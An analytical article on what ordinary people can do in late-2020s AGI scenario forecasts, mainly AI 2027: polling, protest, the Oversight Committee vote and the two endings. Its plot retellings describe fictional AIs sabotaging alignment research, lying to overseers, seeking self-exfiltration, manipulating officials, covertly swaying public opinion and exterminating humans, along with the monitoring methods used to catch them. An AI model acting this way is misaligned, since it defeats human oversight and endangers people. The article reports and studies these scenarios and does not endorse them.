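# The public's role in late-2020s AGI scenario forecasts

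## What are AGI scenario forecasts, and how can the public act in them?

An AGI scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of how artificial general intelligence could arrive and what would follow, meant to be plausible and checkable. Several groups have published such stories since 2024, most of them set in the late 2020s. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, released in April 2025. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Company leaders, presidents and AI systems make most of the decisions in these stories. Ordinary people lose jobs, march, answer pollsters and receive payments, which raises the question of whether anything they do changes how the stories end.

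*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a skilled human can do. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in AI ability that occurs when AI systems do most of the research that improves AI, so each improvement speeds up the next. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), AI assistance at OpenBrain, the fictional leading American AI company, makes algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they otherwise would in early 2026, three times as fast in January 2027 and about fifty times as fast that September.

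*Internal deployment* is a company's own use of an AI model before, or instead of, releasing it to the public. The research that drives an intelligence explosion happens inside the company, so customers, voters and journalists may not see the strongest models at work.

### How the authors wrote AI 2027

Five people published the scenario on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI. Eli Lifland ranks first all-time in the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting competition. Thomas Larsen had founded an AI safety advocacy group, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, specialised in forecasting AI chip production. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the others' material as a readable story.

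The authors started from the present day and wrote the first period, up to mid-2025. They then asked "what would happen next" and wrote the following period, continuing until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again many times. They say they were not aiming for any particular conclusion. The first ending they finished was the race ending, in which OpenBrain continues with a suspect AI system. They then wrote a more hopeful branch, the slowdown ending, from roughly the same premises. The two endings diverge at a vote of the Oversight Committee, a joint body of company leaders and government officials.

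The drafts drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on feedback from over 100 outside reviewers, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. The exercises are role-playing games in which participants act as governments, companies or AI systems through a crisis. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives looser counts of more than a dozen exercises behind the scenario, hundreds of reviewers, and over 30 runs of the game in all. A game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. The game starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The designers chose that moment because they regard it as the last one in their scenario that comes anywhere close to a robust prediction.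 Most games end with someone building superintelligence, and a few escalate to a world war.

### Forecast, advice or fiction

A probability forecast gives the chance of an outcome without specifying how it would come about. For example, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges that a scenario has to pick one path through the future, and that it would be awkward to write in one that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability".

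AI 2027 roughly follows the modal path, the single most likely course of events, which a writer builds by choosing the most likely next step each time. An event's most likely date can fall well before its median date, by which it is more likely than not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the other 44% thinly over later years. The modal year is 2027, but the total probability does not pass 50% until 2030, the median year, and the forecaster thinks it 80% likely that a story set in 2027 is too early. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk, has almost exactly this pattern, with a modal story centred on the end of 2027 and a median around 2030 or 2031, because wars, scandals and regulation can slow things down more than lucky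 breaks can speed them up. Kokotajlo's own median had slipped to 2028 before publication. The team kept the earlier date because it was still the modal one and also, as Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "because it would be annoying to change".

Forecasters can revise their numbers as evidence comes in without changing the scenario they published. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the group expected that, barring a deliberate slowdown, AI would become so good at AI research sometime in 2027 that a company would rather keep its AI systems than the best human researchers.

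One advantage of a fixed story is that anyone can check it against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this for the story's first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best actual score was 74.5%. They had predicted $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Overall, they judged that progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace, a figure they raised to 75% in July 2026. Four months later they calculated that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the story's schedule. These comparisons mostly cover benchmarks, money, computing power and research speed, so good results are only weak evidence that the story's politics are right.

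A scenario can also be a recommendation. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with the subtitle *Plan A*, describes a 2029 deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its authors call it primarily a recommendation. They do not expect anyone to adopt the plan, but they do predict what would follow if it were adopted, so readers can judge them on those predictions but not on whether the deal happens. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander credits the proposal to a "hypothetical wise statesman president". Timewell (2026), in a digest for executives, reports that the authors put the odds on the plan at 3% to 15%. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend what would be good, even to an audience that will probably not listen.

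Scenario forecasts are closer to fiction than readers might expect from their spreadsheets. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) describes AI 2027 as "rigorously researched science fiction", produced by honing hundreds of predictions for nearly a year before a writer turned them into a narrative. A novelist may choose an unlikely event because it makes a better book, but a scenario forecaster who does so has made a mistake. The AI Futures Project still concedes that any forecast this specific "will inevitably be inaccurate".

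### The other scenarios

Besides AI 2027, a prediction, and AI 2040, a recommendation, a handful of works make up the genre or border on it.

- *What 2026 Looks Like* (August 2021) is Kokotajlo's earlier solo effort, and a prediction. It foresaw American export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT.
- *AI and Leviathan* (2023), by the economist Samuel Hammond, is mainly a prediction, about what AI does to the institutions of the state.
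- *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that AGI by 2027 is plausible and that the American government will end up running the effort to build what comes next. It mixes prediction with advice, and The Star classes it as a manifesto.
- *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* (2025), by Joshua Clymer, tells how an AI system escapes its makers' control. It depicts a danger and does not set out a plan.
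- *A History of the Future* (2025), by Rudolf Laine, follows economics and politics up to 2040, and is a prediction in the same loose sense as AI 2027.
- The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* (2025) comes from a European think tank and has five scenarios with two endings each. They range from a plateau in AI ability to an intelligence explosion. The authors offer them to policymakers as plausible possibilities, neither predictions nor recommendations.
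- The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also has five, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". Its authors decline to estimate how likely each one is. They also leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can test policies against the stories, and this leaves out whatever British voters might get their government to do.

### Who the public is, and what it can do

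"The public" here means people who hold no government office and don't work for an AI company. It includes a nurse, a bank's programmer and a union organiser, but not a senator or an engineer at OpenBrain, so a walkout by OpenBrain's staff would be pressure from insiders. *Citizen leverage* is the means by which ordinary people can make leaders take account of them, such as votes, labour, taxes, spending and protest.

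Americans vote on fixed dates, choosing the whole House of Representatives every two years and a president every four. Between elections, votes matter only if officials change course early because they expect to lose their seats over AI. Constituents can use that fear to press members of Congress, warning them through calls, letters and crowded town-hall meetings how the next election may go. Congress can respond with hearings, subpoenas, budget cuts or a law. Passing a law is hard because it needs a majority in both chambers and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. People can protest without waiting for an election or winning a majority. Protests show officials how strongly people feel, and a big enough crowd can cause disruption directly by blocking a road or a gate.

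Strikes and boycotts put pressure on companies without going through the government. Strikes lose force as AI takes over workers' tasks, because employers need the strikers less. Boycotts work only if the company needs the customers who leave, and an AI company funded by investors, or by contracts with businesses and the military, can withstand many cancelled subscriptions.

The public can also act through local permitting. A data centre needs land, electricity and often water, and in many places a county board or city council has to approve the building. Residents can fill a county hearing even if they could never influence Congress. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's computing cluster is a network of campuses across the country, already drawing 2 gigawatts in late 2025, so in principle its builders would need approval in many such places. But if one county refuses, the builders may just move the project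 to another, and a refusal doesn't affect computers that are already running.

Scenario writers can also reduce the public's role to a single factor that is either present or absent. In describing its method, the Centre for Future Generations lists "public backlash" among 25 factors that might shape the future of AI, and defines it as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. The researchers judged that a backlash would make companies more likely to stop scaling up their models and states more likely to sign a safety agreement. They left it out of the nine core factors used to build their scenarios because it works through other factors further down the causal chain. The scheme links public opinion directly to outcomes, without explaining how opinion would produce them or how long that would take.

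### Approval, salience and the pivotal test

Pollsters measure whether people dislike something separately from whether they care enough to act on it. *Net approval* is the percentage who approve minus the percentage who disapprove. In AI 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain in July 2027, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure, so its net approval is 25 − 60 = −35. *Salience* is how important people consider an issue compared with other issues, whichever side they take. A common measure is the most-important-problem poll, in which the polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, without offering a list of answers. In the scenario, 20% name AI in October 2027.

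Among 1,000 Americans, these figures would mean that 600 disapprove of OpenBrain and 200 name AI as the top problem. Even if all 200 also disapprove of OpenBrain, at least 400 people dislike the company but worry more about something else. A politician deciding whether to take on OpenBrain will pay close attention to the 200, because they are the most likely to vote based on the issue. If only 2% named AI, net approval could still be −35, but the politician would have only 20 such people to worry about. Salience can also fall without anyone's opinion of AI improving, because a recession or a war would lead many of the same people to name that as the top problem instead.

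Neither measure establishes whether public opinion changed anything. Public opinion is *pivotal* to a decision if the decision would have been different without it. We can test this for a particular decision by imagining that the public did not mind and everything else stayed the same. Suppose a county board refuses a permit for a data centre after 400 residents object. Their opposition was pivotal if the board would otherwise have approved the permit, but not if it would have refused anyway because the site floods.

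Whether public opinion is pivotal depends on the decision in question. A government might open a retraining scheme only because voters are angry about AI, yet go on building AI. Opinion is then pivotal to the scheme but not to the building. Mixed motives are harder to assess. Officials who fear both an unsafe system and an angry electorate might have acted on either fear alone. In that case, removing the anger would not change the decision, even though it was a real reason for it. Historians can look for memos and testimony about real decisions. For an invented decision, the only evidence is the motives the authors give their characters and the reasons in the authors' notes.

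## What happens to ordinary people in AI 2027?

Ordinary people first appear in AI 2027 as hesitant customers. In mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can use a computer to order a burrito or add up the month's expenses. Few people use them regularly. The agents bungle tasks, the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month, and most users won't let them buy anything without asking first. In early 2026, OpenBrain releases Agent-1, which Kokotajlo and colleagues compare to a scatterbrained employee who does well under a careful manager. Workers who learn to manage Agent-1 give it the routine parts of their jobs.

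### Late 2026: the first jobs go

By late 2026 OpenBrain also sells Agent-1-mini, at a tenth of Agent-1's price. The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, because AI can do everything that a computer science degree teaches. Programmers who know how to direct and check teams of AIs earn very well. The stock market has risen 30% in a year. Many people fear the next models will take their jobs, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

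AI 2027 describes the protest in half a sentence, without saying who organises it, what the protesters demand or whether any official responds. The protest comes straight after a mention of the fear of losing jobs, so jobs are the most likely grievance, but the scenario doesn't say that the protesters are sacked programmers. A footnote mentions more protests in 2027 by people worried about their jobs, without giving numbers. The story includes no strikes, boycotts or campaigns against data centres.

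Kokotajlo and colleagues consider their forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because they extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. Those trends don't help predict the size of a protest. Lifland and Kokotajlo's scorecard for 2025 doesn't help either, because AI 2027 has no figures for jobs, protest or approval that early.

### January to June 2027: what 250 people know

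In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that the company's new model, Agent-2, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection if it escaped and wanted to survive. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing the model, but it also wants to keep Agent-2 working on AI research.

In AI 2027, about 250 people in the United States, fewer than one in a million, know everything Agent-2 can do. Of these, 200 work at OpenBrain: 140 on making the models more capable, 25 on security and monitoring, 15 on assessing dangers, 10 on alignment (making the AI's goals match what its makers intend) and 10 as executives. The other 50 are government officials. Fifteen work at the White House, ten each at the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and five at the AI Safety Institute, which tests models for the government.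 None are from Congress, the courts or the Labor Department.

Chinese spies inside OpenBrain also know about Agent-2, and in February China steals it. After that, China's leaders presumably understand Agent-2 better than most American senators do.

The figure of 250 applies only to Agent-2 in January. AI 2027 gives no count for later models, so the number of people who know the secret in September is unknown. It does describe the gap between what OpenBrain sells and what it uses internally. The table shows this gap, excluding minor releases.

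| Date in 2027 | OpenBrain's models on public sale | Best model inside OpenBrain | What the inside model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-1, Agent-1-mini | Agent-2 | Nearly matches top human experts at designing and running experiments |
| March | Agent-1, Agent-1-mini | Agent-3 | Writes code better than any human |
| July | Agent-3-mini | Agent-3 | As in March, with further training |
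| September | Agent-3-mini | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human |

In May, most people still underestimate how fast AI is improving, including academics, politicians, government employees and journalists. Kokotajlo and colleagues say this is because very few people have access to the newest models and because superintelligence sounds like science fiction. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander adds another reason. He expects companies to release few new models during an intelligence explosion because they would rather spend the resources on speeding it up.

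Secrecy also protects jobs for a while. The President's advisers, who have seen an early version of Agent-3, wonder whether an economic crisis is coming. They are somewhat reassured that OpenBrain has no near-term plan to release Agent-2 or Agent-3, since an unreleased model will not replace many workers outside the company.

Some outsiders help build Agent-2, though they appear only once in the scenario. OpenBrain pays people to record themselves working through long tasks, then trains the model on the recordings so that it learns to do the same kind of work. AI 2027 estimates that this takes 20,000 full-time workers, twice the number who protest in Washington. At $100 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, each worker earns $200,000, for a total of $4 billion.

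### July to October 2027: AGI goes on sale

In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini. The model costs a tenth as much to run as Agent-3 and is still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. Companies almost stop hiring new programmers, while consultants who help businesses adopt AI do better than ever. Nearly every white-collar profession has several credible startups promising to disrupt it. Players get polished video games that took only a month to make, and 10% of Americans, mostly young people, consider an AI a close friend.

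Outside evaluators get the model just a week before its release. One retrains it on public data about biological weapons and finds that it can guide amateurs through making one. The model resists such requests while it runs on OpenBrain's servers. AI 2027 doesn't say whether anyone tells the public in July about the finding.

In AI 2027, people use Agent-3-mini but dislike OpenBrain, the company that makes it, whose net approval is −35%. The only reason AI 2027 gives is that the public still sees AI as a plot by big technology companies to steal jobs. The poll measures approval of OpenBrain, not AI in general, so the 60% who disapprove could include people who use Agent-3-mini every day.

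By August, net approval is falling towards −40%. White House officials know that AI is deeply unpopular, but they believe they will lose to China if they stop developing it. They offer job training and unemployment insurance, point to the booming stock market, and then focus on the arms race.

In October a whistleblower's leak reveals Agent-4's existence to the public. By then AI does 25% of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, yet unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year and is well within its historic range. Both figures can be true. If 40 of every 100 workers had remote jobs in 2024, AI now does ten of those jobs, and one more person in the hundred is unemployed. The other nine may have found different work, including jobs that AI created, or stopped looking, in which case the unemployment rate doesn't count them. Economists in the story disagree about AI's overall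 effect, but because unemployment has risen so little, most of the anger in 2027 must come from people who still have work and who fear losing it or distrust the companies.

All these numbers are guesses, and they are weaker than the story's figures for computing power. They are for dates after April 2027, and the AI Futures Project claims little robustness for its story beyond that point. The research supplements that Astral Codex Ten lists cover computing power, timelines, the speed of the intelligence explosion, security and AI systems' goals, but not employment or public opinion. The net approval of −35% is best read as "unpopular", and the argument would be the same if it were −20%.

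### Life in the race ending

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 after the Oversight Committee's vote in October 2027, and Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests.

The public's anger disappears within about two months. There is a massive backlash in October, but the holiday season is a time of "incredible optimism", with a fast-growing economy, friendlier politics and impressive new apps on every phone. AI 2027 carefully explains how Agent-5 wins over officials by giving excellent advice and trading favours, but not what changes the minds of the 60% who disapproved of OpenBrain in July, most of whom cannot yet talk to Agent-5. A few people warn that Agent-5 is gathering power, and others dismiss them as conspiracy theorists. AI 2027 says December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans could plausibly have kept control of their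 future.

In AI 2027, Agent-5 reaches the public in 2028. People lose their jobs, but copies of Agent-5 in government manage the change so well that workers are happy to be replaced, and the politicians it advises are unusually generous to them. New medicines arrive every week. Many displaced workers move to special economic zones, where governments have waived the usual rules so that AI can build factories quickly. They are spectacularly well paid, and Agent-5 directs every detail of their construction work through their phones and augmented-reality glasses.

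In AI 2027, people realise by the end of 2029 that they are obsolete. A few still find things to sell to the robot economy, such as old equipment for scrap. Everyone else either keeps a job in appearance only or lives on a luxurious basic income. Poverty has ended and most diseases have cures. Most people who are still frightened or unhappy distract themselves with new forms of entertainment, while the rest post angry messages that change nothing. Few would resist even if they saw a reason to, because the AIs have captured the political institutions so thoroughly.

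By early 2030 the robots' factories need the land where people live. In mid-2030 Consensus-1, the AI that has replaced both the American and the Chinese systems, releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. The attack comes less than three years after the backlash of October 2027. Until the attack, nearly everyone grows richer and people trust the AIs more with each quiet week, so the public sees no decline to react to.

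### Life in the slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, people stay unhappy for longer. The President and OpenBrain's chief executive say they are taking safety very seriously, but the public doesn't believe them. Some people want AI shut down completely, while others want to race faster. Some want the government to rescue them, and others blame it for the whole problem. Activists call for a universal basic income and open-source AI. AI tops Gallup's most-important-problem poll for the first time, and Congress sends payments to displaced workers.

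The story then doesn't mention the public again until February 2028, when people are "restless" and job losses are speeding up. When the presidential campaign gets going in March, most people still want AI to stop.

Public opinion of AI improves between May and July. In May, the President announces that superhuman AI exists, and OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4, the superintelligence it built in place of Agent-4's line. The model is instructed to improve public sentiment about AI, and a footnote says the public isn't told. In July, the United States and China agree to a peace treaty, and Americans, who have long felt that AI was something "inflicted upon them", become optimistic for the first time in years. AI 2027 links this change to the treaty but doesn't say how much of it came from people's improved prospects and how much from persuasion by a superhuman AI.

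In the slowdown ending, people are again happy to give up their jobs by October 2028. AI 2027 describes this in almost the same words as in the race ending, with Safer-4 in place of Agent-5: the transition is managed skilfully, politicians are generous and new medicines arrive every week. A displaced accountant in 2028 would have much the same experience in both endings. They could not tell from daily life whether the AI running the transition was loyal or planning to kill everyone, so people's contentment in the scenario is not evidence that things are going well.

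For ordinary people, the endings of AI 2027 don't diverge until 2029 and 2030. In the slowdown ending, robots become commonplace, cities are clean and safe, and basic income and foreign aid end poverty even in developing countries. Inequality still grows enormously. Everyone has enough, but naturally scarce goods, such as Manhattan penthouses, become even harder to afford, and even the richest tycoons rank below the very small group of people who control the AIs.

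In AI 2027, some people do makeshift government jobs and others live on the basic income. Many settle for consumerism and are happy enough, while others turn to religion or reject consumer life. The government mostly leaves them to work this out themselves. A superintelligent adviser on their phone helps most people by answering questions about their lives honestly "except on certain topics", which the scenario does not name. The government also runs a superintelligent surveillance system, mostly against real crime, and the AI's skill at public relations softens much of the dissent. In the 2030s people begin to settle the solar system.

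AI 2027 predicts that the long run in this ending will be very good for most people, compared with what they expected in 2025. It also says that getting there takes luck and optimistic assumptions about alignment, and it does not endorse many of the choices made along the way. Astral Codex Ten concedes that AI 2027 is "pretty vague" about social change after superintelligence, because so much depends on which technologies arrive and in what order. The pictures of 2029 are illustrations and deserve less weight than even the rough job figures for 2027.

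### Who has no voice

No ordinary individual appears in AI 2027, which describes the public through percentages, moods and crowds. Ordinary people come closest to speaking in September 2028, when they ask the Vice President at town-hall meetings who controls the AIs. Trade unions and local governments play no part. Factory workers appear mainly as manual labor for an AI that watches them through cameras and tells them where to fit each piece.

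People outside the United States have even less of a role. European leaders accuse America of creating rogue AGI, and the Indian and Israeli governments join calls for a pause, but their citizens don't appear. AI 2027 gives one sentence to the Middle East, Africa and South America, home to more than two billion people, in which they "watch uneasily" as their influence fades. Both superpowers plan around Taiwan's chip factories, and China prepares to invade, but the Taiwanese people don't appear either.

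Chinese citizens welcome the treaty in 2028 and then, in the slowdown ending, hold pro-democracy protests around 2030. China's own AI systems sabotage the government's attempt to suppress them. The protests grow into a bloodless coup followed by elections, an outcome the American and Chinese superintelligences had been planning for years. No other protest movement in the story visibly brings down a government.

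## Does public pressure change any decision in AI 2027?

The American public comes closest to changing the course of AI 2027 in October 2027, when a leak turns a general dislike of AI into a political crisis. Until then, that dislike had led only to job training and unemployment insurance. The leak directs public anger at a particular AI system just before a vote on whether OpenBrain should keep using it.

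### The leaked memo

By September, OpenBrain's researchers suspect that Agent-4 is working against them. Agent-3, which monitors it, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so the result suggests that Agent-4 has been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated tasks. The researchers describe their concerns in an internal memo. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and have it design a more transparent successor. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind.

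The public has not yet heard of Agent-4 when OpenBrain's own staff suggest suspending it. The leak also comes from staff, although the company had tried to prevent one. In May, while its employees were getting security clearances, OpenBrain sidelined or fired people sympathetic to AI safety in case they became whistleblowers.

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times anyway. The newspaper reports that OpenBrain has a secret AI that is out of control. It also cites tests in which Agent-4 was extremely capable with biological weapons, highly persuasive and able to automate most white-collar jobs. A massive backlash follows, helped by Chinese and Russian propaganda bots, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

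In AI 2027, the technology industry and the intelligence agencies argue that AGI is inevitable and that America has to build it first. Congress doesn't accept this and subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say that stopping AI is their top priority. Some worry about jobs, others about misalignment or dangerous capabilities. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

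The public learns about Agent-4 only because an insider takes a risk. *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) is a Lawfare podcast discussion held twelve days after the scenario's publication. In it, Lifland pointed to transparency proposals by Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball that would give the public and the government a better view inside AI companies.

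A fair test of public opinion would keep the leak and remove only the anger. Officials, legislators and foreign governments also read the article, and they might act on it even if voters didn't care. AI 2027 doesn't reveal whether the White House knew about the memo before the newspaper printed it, so the White House may have learned of it from the article.

### Creating the Oversight Committee

The White House responds by expanding its existing contract with OpenBrain to set up the Oversight Committee, which manages the company jointly with the government. Congress doesn't have to pass a law, so legislators who want to stop AI get no vote on the arrangement.

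AI 2027 gives the government three motives for tightening its control: fear of misalignment, fear of a private company with too much power, and ordinary concerns such as job losses. Only the last is plainly a voters' concern. Officials were also nervous before the leak, because AI progress had repeatedly surprised them over the past year. If the public had ignored the article, officials would still have had two strong reasons to tighten control, and they would probably have done so, perhaps a little later.

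Public anger may well have affected the committee's timing, though. Once the committee exists, the White House announces that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has now established the oversight it needed, which sounds like a response to angry voters. Public opinion contributes to the committee's creation but is probably not pivotal.

In the same month, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off after intense protests by OpenBrain's employees. It might well have gone ahead without those protests. The company needs its employees' cooperation, which they can withdraw at once. This is the only American protest in AI 2027 with a stated effect on a decision, and the protesters are insiders.

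### Who sits on the committee

The committee's 6–4 votes imply ten voting members, assuming nobody abstains, but AI 2027 doesn't specify how many are company leaders and how many are government employees. In the slowdown ending, the committee grows in November to include five to ten technology executives, some from rival companies, and five to ten government officials. The President is one of the officials and the only member AI 2027 identifies as holding elected office.

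AI 2027 mentions no seats on the committee for Congress, the courts, state governments, trade unions, allied countries or ordinary citizens. The researchers who are worried about Agent-4 brief the committee, but there is no sign that they have a vote. The AI Futures Project later wrote a plan that it does recommend, which Axios reports calls for more transparency from AI companies and for spreading power across more companies and countries.

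Voters don't seem to know much about the committee. Almost a year after its creation, people at town-hall meetings still have to ask who controls the AIs, and the Vice President answers without giving details, so the members' individual votes are presumably secret. A member who votes to keep using Agent-4 therefore has little reason to fear public punishment, which weakens the pressure on everyone except the President and the President's party.

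### The two votes

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 inside OpenBrain. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Two members would have to switch sides to turn the first result into the second. If only one switched, the vote would tie 5–5, and AI 2027 gives no rule for breaking a tie. Agent-4 is already in use, so a tie would probably leave it running.

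AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears of misalignment. But the race ending has the same pressure, since both endings include the leak, the backlash, the subpoenas and the poll, and six members still vote to continue. Pressure on this scale is therefore not enough to produce a slowdown, and it can't explain why two members vote differently in the slowdown ending. AI 2027 doesn't offer another explanation. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave the vote two results because they wanted to show two outcomes from one starting point.

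Public pressure could still be necessary for the slowdown. If even one of the six members needed that pressure to vote for it, then without it support would fall to five and the slowdown would probably fail. If all six were frightened enough of Agent-4 to vote for a slowdown anyway, public opinion only gave them an additional reason.

The chief executive's compromise is a reason to doubt that public pressure changes any decision. While pretending to be neutral, the chief executive proposes extra safety training and better monitoring for Agent-4, so that OpenBrain can continue at almost full speed. A committee member who mainly fears the public can vote for this and tell people that the AI is now safer. Outsiders can't check, since Agent-4 runs only inside the company. In the race ending, OpenBrain tells the public that it is adding safety measures, but they are quick fixes that make the warning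 signs go away. A member who mainly fears Agent-4 has a much stronger reason to reject the compromise. Fear of Agent-4 therefore probably matters more to the slowdown than public pressure does.

The way AI 2027's endings were written is also evidence against the public having much influence. The race ending was written as the most plausible one, and the slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control. The slowdown ending needed a vote to slow down, and public pressure was a believable reason for one. On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo briefly described the split as a choice between investigating the warning signs properly and patching them over, without mentioning the leak or the public.

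Still, AI 2027 puts public pressure first in explaining the vote, when it could have cited the members' fears alone. The evidence suggests that public pressure contributed to the decision in the slowdown ending and may have been pivotal. In the race ending, which AI 2027 presents as more plausible, public pressure fails to stop the use of Agent-4.

### What the slowdown changes

The vote leaves Agent-4 running because supporters of racing ahead are still powerful. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 communicate, so they have to send each other messages in English, which people and weaker AIs can read. The alignment team, with several dozen outside experts, questions isolated copies about their earlier research and catches them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain's leaders then shut Agent-4 down because of this evidence, which the vote gave the team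 time to collect.

If public pressure was decisive, it delayed superintelligence by about four months, from December 2027 in the race ending to April 2028 in the slowdown ending. By January 2028, OpenBrain has Safer-2, which it considers aligned and which roughly matches Agent-4 as it was in October. In the story, the delay saves humanity because OpenBrain uses the time to build an AI that follows its instructions.

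In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo called a last-minute pause by the developers a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) departs from the slowdown ending's assumption that OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 after discovering it is misaligned.

### Why Congress and the courts don't stop OpenBrain

AI 2027 rules out Congress as a route for public pressure. In the February 2027 section, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the executive branch is basically the only actor able to stop OpenBrain. They explain in a footnote that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President, and too poorly informed, but they don't specify which of these faults belongs to which institution.

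OpenBrain also benefits from staying on good terms with the White House. The administration can cut red tape, help with security, override state laws and perhaps slow down competitors. Overriding state laws matters for the public because state legislatures would be the obvious place for people to turn if Congress did nothing.

This explanation holds only partly after the leak. By October, Congress knows about Agent-4 and many of its members want to stop AI, so it is no longer uninformed or very deferential, but it is still slow and divided. The committee decides within the same month, while a subpoena can take weeks to produce a witness and the President can veto a bill. In AI 2027, the subpoenas have no stated result, no hearing takes place, and no legislator blocks money for OpenBrain's government contract.

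In the slowdown ending, Congress makes payments to displaced workers. It probably would not do so without public anger, because unemployment has risen too little to force legislators to act. The payments do not affect AI development.

### The refused pause

In the race ending, a decision in November 2027 goes against the public's wishes. China is three months behind and wants both countries to slow down, because its leader understands that a sufficiently advanced American AI could bring down the Chinese government and is frightened by evidence that the AIs are misaligned. China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. The American public mostly supports negotiating.

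OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that they shouldn't stop while they are winning. The President agrees, and the race continues. AI 2027 describes no protest over the decision to continue, no response from Congress and no fall in the President's support.

Public opinion clearly does not change the President's decision in AI 2027, which is the opposite of what most people want. Fear of losing an election might have changed it, but the next presidential vote is a year away. The President also hears from a company that is being manipulated by its own AI, Agent-5. Agent-5 makes sure that the Oversight Committee sees evidence in Agent-5's favour and none that would make the members stop.

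Most of the public wants talks, which are the safer course, but the President does not. Negotiations could have failed, and people who support talks might still oppose a pause on some terms. But humans probably lose their last chance to keep control by the end of the following month.

### Decisions in the slowdown ending

OpenBrain loses its lead over China because of the slowdown. To protect the company's position, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. OpenBrain's five closest American competitors have to close their AGI projects and sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

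White House officials draw up the plan to merge rival companies' projects into OpenBrain in August, before the leak. They expect severe political and legal problems if the companies resist. In November, the companies' leaders agree not to sue and to accept token payments in exchange for places in the merged project. Their consent makes the takeover possible, and the account of the deal doesn't mention the public. If public pressure did tip the October vote, it also led indirectly to a much larger OpenBrain, a company most Americans disapproved of.

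In February 2028, the President asks Safer-3, OpenBrain's latest AI, for advice on China. It says America could hold its AIs back and let China overtake it, race hard until it can crush China but risk a nuclear war, or make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants. After consulting advisers and the Oversight Committee, the President chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose". Most people still want AI to stop, and politicians across the spectrum demand stricter controls, but the policy doesn't change. Much the same group of leaders that now backs the race had voted to slow down four months earlier because of public pressure.

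The treaty of July 2028 is the other major decision that AI 2027 attributes partly to public opinion. It also cites unease about the speed of AI progress and the AIs' convincing case that each country could verify the other's compliance. Similar talks in December had produced nothing because neither government wanted to appear to give in and neither trusted the technical checks. The new case for verification removes the second obstacle, and public support may help with the first, since a leader can sign a popular treaty without looking weak.

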